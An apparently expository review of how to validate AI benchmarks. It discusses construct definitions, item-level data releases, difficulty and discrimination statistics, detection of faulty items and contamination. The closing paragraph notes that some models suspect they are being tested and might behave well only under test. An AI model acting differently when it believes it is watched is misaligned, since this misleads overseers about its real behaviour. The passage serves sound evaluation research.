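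| Module | What the builders decide | HELM's choice | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Which constructs to measure and how to define them | A definition of bias that requires no knowledge of the broader social context | Can anyone define bias without that context? |
| Content | Which items could bring out the evidence | Existing datasets, including BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions | Why would these questions reveal bias? |
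| Adaptation | How to instruct or train each model | The same five worked examples for every model | Does this format suit all models equally well? |
| Assembly | Which of the available items to use | At most 1,000 items per dataset | How did the builders select them? |
| Evidence | How to score responses and combine the scores | Counts of words linked to demographic groups | Do these counts capture bias? |

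The last module shows most clearly why description isn't enough. HELM has a list of words for each group, such as the names "gomez" and "martinez" for Hispanic people. The metric counts how often each group's words occur in a model's outputs and compares the result with a uniform distribution, where every group appears equally often. Suppose a model's outputs contain 50 words from the White list, 30 from the Hispanic list and 20 from the Asian list. A uniform distribution would give each group a third, so the outputs count as biased.

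HELM's creators described the groups and word lists well, but Liu and colleagues found little justification for using these groups or for expecting equal shares. An accurate answer about Mexican presidents will contain mostly Hispanic names, which would move the score away from the supposed ideal. A model could also mention every group equally often while insulting one of them. BoolQ is an especially odd source of evidence because a model that answers its questions as intended outputs only "yes" or "no", with no names to count.

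There were similar gaps in the other two case studies. SuperGLUE combines eight existing datasets to measure general language understanding. Its paper introduces narrower constructs such as causal reasoning but doesn't define them or explain how they add up to general understanding. BoolQ's paper mentions dividing the items into training, development and test sets but doesn't explain how or why the builders chose the test items. Neither benchmark specifies how to instruct or train the models, so two published scores may come from quite different conditions. When the builders of SuperGLUE and HELM justified their metrics, they often just appealed to standard practice or earlier work.

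Three benchmarks are weak evidence about a whole field, and these three overlap because SuperGLUE and HELM both contain BoolQ. Liu and colleagues also relied only on the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not on websites or code. They could therefore show that a paper lacked a justification, but not that the builders had none or that the scores were wrong.

Desai and colleagues provide some of the missing empirical evidence, using a different bias benchmark, BBQ. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with their rankings on other bias benchmarks. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the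 only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

They also found that benchmarks with the same score format, such as free responses graded by an LLM judge, tended to rank models similarly, and that a shared format predicted this agreement better than a shared construct did. A builder who adopts the usual metric without justifying it may therefore be measuring partly how well models do under that kind of scoring.

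### How common the gaps are

For a wider view, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmark papers from six leading conferences. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024, and a keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened out unsuitable articles, leaving 522 for 29 expert reviewers, who selected the final 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each. Their main findings were:

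- 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned something contested, such as harmlessness.
- 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

About four in ten benchmarks reused material from earlier ones, so the reuse that Liu and colleagues criticized is common. The low figure for real-world tasks fits Liao and Xiao's complaint about context. But the two studies seem to disagree about validity evidence, since Liu and colleagues found hardly any and Bean and colleagues found it in about half the papers.

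Much of this difference probably comes from the standard used. Bean and colleagues counted cases in which researchers merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better, which in Liu's terms is a justification without support. The reviewers' judgments were also uncertain, since the two who independently assessed 46 of the papers agreed only moderately (average kappa 0.524). The review confirms that weak justification is widespread, but the exact percentages depend on how strictly one reads a paper.

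Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are mainly concerned with the contested definitions and adapt a framework from political science. It has four levels: the background concept with all its possible meanings, a "systematized" concept with an explicit definition, the instruments that measure it, and the resulting measurements. To measure text that demeans social groups, for example, researchers might first define it by patterns such as comparing a group to animals or a disease, before writing instructions for the people who count those patterns. Liu's capability module also requires a definition, but Wallach and colleagues make it a separate stage so that users and members of the affected groups can debate it without understanding the technical instruments. Had HELM used this framework, that debate would have come before anyone made a list of names. Liu's framework gives more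 detailed guidance on prompts and selecting items, so builders could sensibly use the two together.

### Costs and use in practice

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the documentation and validity experiments could be expensive and time-consuming, and might even discourage people from building benchmarks. For the astronomy benchmark, each answer took an astronomer about 30 minutes, so 40 answers took around 20 hours of expert work, not counting the final check. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors. Because they released their data, someone building a new benchmark can run some of the same models on it and compare the rankings with fairly little computing.

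Liu and colleagues also worry that people will treat the worksheet as a checklist. A team could fill in all 20 boxes with what it had already decided to do, which would make the benchmark look more rigorous without improving it. The support questions protect best against this because a good answer requires evidence that others can inspect.

The 2024 paper applied the framework only to existing benchmarks and left its usefulness for building new ones to future work. Benchmarks clearly built with it from the start are hard to find, but some recent ones follow parts of the approach. *L2-Bench* (2026), which tests models on second-language teaching, documents how its team derived competencies from existing teaching and professional frameworks, and reports a validation study with practitioners. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) draws on Mislevy's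 work and limits its claims to observed performance, without inferring an underlying competence. The clinical benchmark links every scoring criterion that makes a medical claim to a source passage. Its team also compared 1,296 automatic grading decisions with the majority vote of three physicians and found high agreement. Agreement was lower on the application of evidence, where the models were weakest.

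Xiao's project for Schmidt Sciences includes a planned AI-powered toolkit with modules for defining a benchmark's objectives, creating a blueprint and assembling a customized benchmark. It could save designers a lot of time describing and justifying their choices. Supporting those choices with evidence is harder to automate. A language model can write a plausible reason for using BoolQ to measure bias, but checking whether that reason is correct requires data.

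## Checking a benchmark question by question

Researchers need to see how models answered individual questions to check a reason like that, but evaluators mostly publish totals. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* that evaluators should release item-level data by default, meaning the content of every item and each model's response and score. Xiao is the last author of this position paper, which first appeared in April 2026.

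Test developers in education and psychology already work this way. They try new questions on a sample of people, study how each one performs, and fix or drop the bad ones before the test counts. A review such as Bean and colleagues' can show whether a benchmark's builders justified their design, but it can't identify which questions don't work.

To show that releasing such data is feasible, the team built OpenEval, a public archive that puts results from many benchmarks into one format. Each entry contains the item, the prompt, the model's settings, its full response and the score. According to Jiang and colleagues, the archive has 155,000 items and 10 million responses, or about 65 responses per item. The April version listed 225,000 items and 8 million responses. The team started with results from HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and others have begun to contribute. In autumn 2026, Open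 Eval Commons, the non-profit that hosts the archive, received a submission of 2,074 items with responses from 25 models.

### Difficulty and discrimination

The basic analysis uses two statistics from classical test theory. An item's difficulty, $p_i$, is the average share of the available points that models earn on it, so despite the name, a high value means an easy item. Its discrimination, $r_i$, is the correlation across models between the score on the item and the total score on all the other items:

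$$p_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} x_{mi} \qquad\qquad r_i = \mathrm{corr}\Big(x_{mi},\ \sum_{k \neq i} x_{mk}\Big)$$

$M$ is the number of models and $x_{mi}$ is model $m$'s score on item $i$, from 0 to 1. The total excludes item $i$ because otherwise the item would be correlated partly with itself.

Suppose six models score 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 on the rest of a test, and only the two weakest get a particular item right. The difficulty is 2/6, or 0.33. For the discrimination, take each model's distance from the average on both measures. The products of the two distances add up to −40, while the squared distances add up to 1,750 for the rest of the test and 1.33 for the item:

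$$r = \frac{-40}{\sqrt{1750 \times 1.33}} \approx -0.83$$

A good item has a clearly positive value, because models that do well on the rest of the test should tend to get it right. The reverse may have happened here because the answer key is wrong, so that the strong models answered correctly and lost the point. The question may be ambiguous, and the strong models may have chosen a reasonable interpretation that the key doesn't allow. Or the item may be sound but measure a different construct from the others. The result could also be chance. If two of the six models had guessed right at random, there would be a 1 in 15 probability that they were the two weakest. The statistic can't distinguish between these explanations, so someone has to read the item and the responses.

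If every model gets an item right, the item's scores don't vary and the correlation is undefined. The item can't be used to tell which model is better, although a hospital might still want it as a minimum requirement.

### What the analyses found

Jiang and colleagues applied these statistics to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and to its successor MMLU-Pro, which has expert-reviewed questions with more wrong options. They used 567 questions and 66 models from before November 2023 for MMLU, and 1,000 questions and 72 models from after June 2024 for MMLU-Pro.

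MMLU-Pro had far fewer items with low or negative discrimination, as its builders had intended, but some bad items had passed the expert review. In MMLU, 144 items, a quarter of the total, had a difficulty below 0.2, which means models did worse on them than they would have by guessing among four options. The average discrimination of these items was about −0.02, so as a group they did not separate strong models from weak ones. MMLU-Pro, by contrast, was already becoming too easy, since models earned at least 80% of the points on 373 of its items, compared with only two in MMLU.

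The comparison isn't entirely fair, because discrimination, like reliability, depends on how much the models differ. When the team compared items of similar difficulty, MMLU-Pro had higher average discrimination in all five difficulty ranges, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. The team acknowledges that this comparison doesn't separate the effect of better items from the effect of different models.

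An analysis of bAbI, an older collection of simple reasoning tasks, found a problem that a total score would hide. In one task, a typical puzzle states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The team ran a factor analysis on 1,000 such items and grouped those with similar loadings into three clusters. Items in the same cluster tended to have the same answer. A model that tends to answer "wolf", perhaps because people often fear wolves, will get the wolf items right whether or not it can do the deduction. Checking the full responses could confirm this explanation, since such a model should also answer "wolf" when the correct answer is "mouse".

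A similar analysis of MMLU-Pro produced four main factors. The team used GPT-5 to draft a label for each factor from the 100 items most closely tied to it, then revised the labels.

| Factor | Label | Typical item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal, quantitative, multi-step modelling | Calculate the voltage needed in an electrical transformer |
| 2 | Domain-specific recall and simple reasoning | Name the instruments of control that the Federal Reserve uses |
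| 3 | Conceptual understanding and explanation | Say what "hypothesis testing" means |
| 4 | Applied synthesis and case-based judgment | Explain why demand might fall when the price falls |

The team checked these labels against two other benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science) and Omni-MATH (Olympiad mathematics). They expected factor 1 to correlate with both and factor 4 to correlate more with GPQA, and the results broadly matched. Factors 2 and 3 correlated only weakly with either benchmark, which the team counts as evidence of discriminant validity.

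The check is sensible, but the weak correlations have another possible explanation. If nearly all the models get the recall questions right, those scores can't correlate strongly with anything. The labels are also doubtful. When the team repeated the exercise on MMLU, they labeled one factor "conceptual understanding and explanation", but its typical item, a fill-in-the-blank question about the name of a hidden part of the web, looks like plain recall. Jiang and colleagues describe the labels as exploratory.

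### Whether suspicious items are really faulty

The best evidence that item statistics find real errors comes from another group. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the usual practice of summarizing a model by its average score. If that average captures everything the benchmark reveals about a model's ability, the answers must follow a formula called the Rasch model:

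$$P(x_{mi} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - z_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the ability of model $m$, and $z_i$ is the difficulty of item $i$. If more ability raises the chance of success on every item, no two items should correlate negatively, apart from sampling noise. An item that often correlates negatively with others violates this assumption and is worth checking.

Truong and colleagues applied this idea to nine benchmarks, with between 40 and 91 models each, and had reviewers read the 50 most suspicious items from each benchmark. In the best case, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. The faults included:

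- A mathematics item whose answer was seven dollars, where the scoring program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".
- A safety item that used "bird" as slang for a woman, on which models did better if they misunderstood the word and wrote about birds.
- A Thai exam question in which text-recognition software had apparently read the numeral seven as a three, removing the correct answer from the options.

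Errors like these can change a ranking considerably. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were invalid. Truong and colleagues report that the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after an earlier team revised the benchmark.

The study also shows why evaluators should release models' responses as well as their scores. About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were invalid. For about 28 of those, the scoring program was rejecting correct answers, even though the question and the answer key were fine. Nobody could discover this without seeing what the models wrote.

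The 84% figure does not measure how many faulty items the method missed. On GSM8K, the method found many errors early in the list, but its success rate then fell quickly. It is also poor at detecting flaws that all the items share. For example, the items in the hypothetical coding benchmark all reward memorizing one tutorial site, so they would correlate well with one another and look excellent.

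Desai and colleagues used item-level data to test whether different benchmarks measure different abilities. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the item scores and predicted them twice, first assuming that each model had one ability for both benchmarks and then assuming a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the predictions rank a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Assuming separate abilities improved the AUC by only 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The improvement was 0.062 when one benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones, so the method can detect a large difference.

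This seems to conflict with the MMLU-Pro factors, which separate recall from quantitative reasoning. Both results could be right if most benchmarks mix the two kinds of item, since comparing whole benchmarks would then hide the difference. That would strongly support Xiao's case for looking at individual items. But the four factors might be an accident of one dataset, and researchers would need to find them again in new items and models to rule that out.

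### Too few models, and too closely related

Tests for humans often have thousands of test-takers, while language benchmarks often have fewer than 100 models. To see how much this matters, Jiang and colleagues enlarged the MMLU-Pro group to 122 models and repeatedly drew random samples of 72. The discrimination values from these samples correlated with the original ones at 0.97 on average, so the order of the items is fairly stable, but individual values are less certain. Their 90% intervals were 0.23 wide on average, so an item with an estimated discrimination of 0.10 could easily have a true value near zero or 0.2. Item statistics are good for deciding which questions to review first, but a weak value isn't enough reason to delete a question.

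Models are also related to one another. Five developers made 85 of the 122 models, and developers often train on similar data. Removing the models from any one of the five largest developers barely changed the results, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't make the remaining models independent. If all the strong models had memorized the same wrong answer key from a leaked test, the faulty question would appear to separate strong models from weak ones very well. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations and updating the group every quarter. The original MMLU-Pro analysis meets the first two conditions, with 72 models from 14 developers.

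Another problem with factor analysis is that an apparent ability may just reflect model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analyzed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. A standard factor analysis found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared and was moderately related to model size ($R^2 = 0.474$).

Kearns proposes a structured capabilities model, which builds size in from the start:

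$$f = w \log n + \varepsilon$$

A model's capability $f$ depends on its number of parameters $n$, where $w$ is the strength of that effect and $\varepsilon$ is the part that size doesn't explain. Kearns also used an S-shaped curve to relate capability to scores, which flatten out near the guessing level and near 100%. With both changes, three smaller factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that the general factor was a proxy for size.

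However, Kearns also tried the S-shaped curve without the size term, and the three factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference to the split. The full model predicted scores on held-out tasks somewhat better than an existing method, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

A factor related to model size can still measure a real ability, just as a reading test can measure reading even though children's scores rise with age. The risk is giving such a factor too specific a name. Larger and newer models may do better at both graduate science and Olympiad mathematics, which could explain why factor 1 correlated with GPQA and Omni-MATH even if it isn't specifically about quantitative modelling.

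### Objections to releasing the data

The most serious objection is contamination, because once test items are online, developers may train new models on them, deliberately or by accident. Jacovi and colleagues therefore argued in 2023 that researchers should encrypt benchmarks or restrict access to them instead of uploading them as plain text. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy widens the gap between those who hold the data and everyone else. If items and responses are public, outsiders can look for signs of contamination, and developers can filter the items out of their training data.

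This works better for past models than for future ones. Researchers can use released responses to check whether an existing model had seen a test, but detecting contamination doesn't restore the test's value. Filtering depends on developers choosing to do it. Item-level releases can also expose more than the answers, because OpenEval's format has room for a model's written reasoning, which may amount to a worked solution.

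The latest version of the paper proposes safeguards for future models. Evaluators could keep some items private, give access only to registered researchers, or delay publication, for example by one evaluation cycle. A delay protects the test only until the items are published. Private items stay protected longer, but outsiders can't check their answer keys for errors. The most practical compromise is probably to publish items once they are retired and let independent reviewers inspect the ones still in use. According to the paper, nobody has yet established how well its safeguards work.

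In 2025, Sculley and colleagues proposed instead replacing fixed benchmarks with competitions that use new problems. In the first version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues replied that competitions sacrifice reproducibility, which researchers need in order to compare and reuse results, and that item analysis would help organizers write better problems. Competitions protect better against contamination, because no model can have trained on a problem that didn't exist yet. But organizers can't test new problems on many models beforehand without risking a leak, so they may discover a bad problem only after it has affected the result. They could combine the two approaches by publishing the item-level data afterwards.

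Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, object to using tests designed for people. Before comparing two groups on a test, they argue, researchers need evidence of measurement invariance:

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\ g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Among test-takers with the same level $y$ of the trait $\xi$, the distribution $F$ of the answers $X$ must not depend on the group $g$. This can fail on personality tests, where some models agree with almost everything, including both "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet". Because the second answer is scored in reverse, the two average out to 3 on a five-point scale. Human averages lie between 2.89 and 3.66, so such a model appears to have a normal human personality.

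The first version of the position paper replies that the problem is benchmarks that don't make their constructs explicit, not the human-centred approach. This doesn't answer the point about invariance. But the two sides are closer than they seem, because Sühr and colleagues accept that AI-specific tests could use psychometric methods, and researchers need item-level data to test for invariance.

Sühr and colleagues also ask what population a sample of language models is supposed to represent. This question is harder for Xiao's group because an item's discrimination depends on which models are tested, and nobody has defined the right set. Evaluators can partly avoid the problem by choosing models for a specific purpose, such as those a hospital might buy, and recalculating the statistics when the set changes.

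Preparing the data also takes work. Jiang and colleagues consider this work manageable compared with the consequences of basing decisions on unreliable claims, and OpenEval provides conversion and checking tools to reduce it.

### Agents and models that recognize tests

Item statistics work best when each question has a short answer and a clear score. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to fix a program or book a flight, and a single pass or fail doesn't show most of what happened. An agent that misunderstands the task at the start gets the same zero as one that makes a mistake at the end.

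*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) describes AutoTraceGT, a system meant to recover that information. Grounded theory is a method from sociology in which researchers develop categories from their material instead of choosing them in advance. AutoTraceGT applies it to records of agents' actions and produces a codebook of behaviours and an account of how they are related. The study sampled 2,000 records from each of three environments, including software engineering, where the only label was success or failure. It also used records in which experts had identified the type and cause of each failure. This kind of analysis could suggest which constructs an agent benchmark should measure, but researchers would still need to check whether the categories are reliable and hold for other tasks.

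Models may also recognize that they are being tested, a problem the position paper doesn't discuss. Some recent models have written during evaluations that they suspected a test. This matters less for a mathematics question than for a safety test, where a model might behave well only because it suspects it is being tested. Researchers could search the stored responses for such suspicions, but they would miss any that a model didn't write down. If all the models behaved better under test, every item could still discriminate well between them, and the scores would misrepresent how the models behave in real use.
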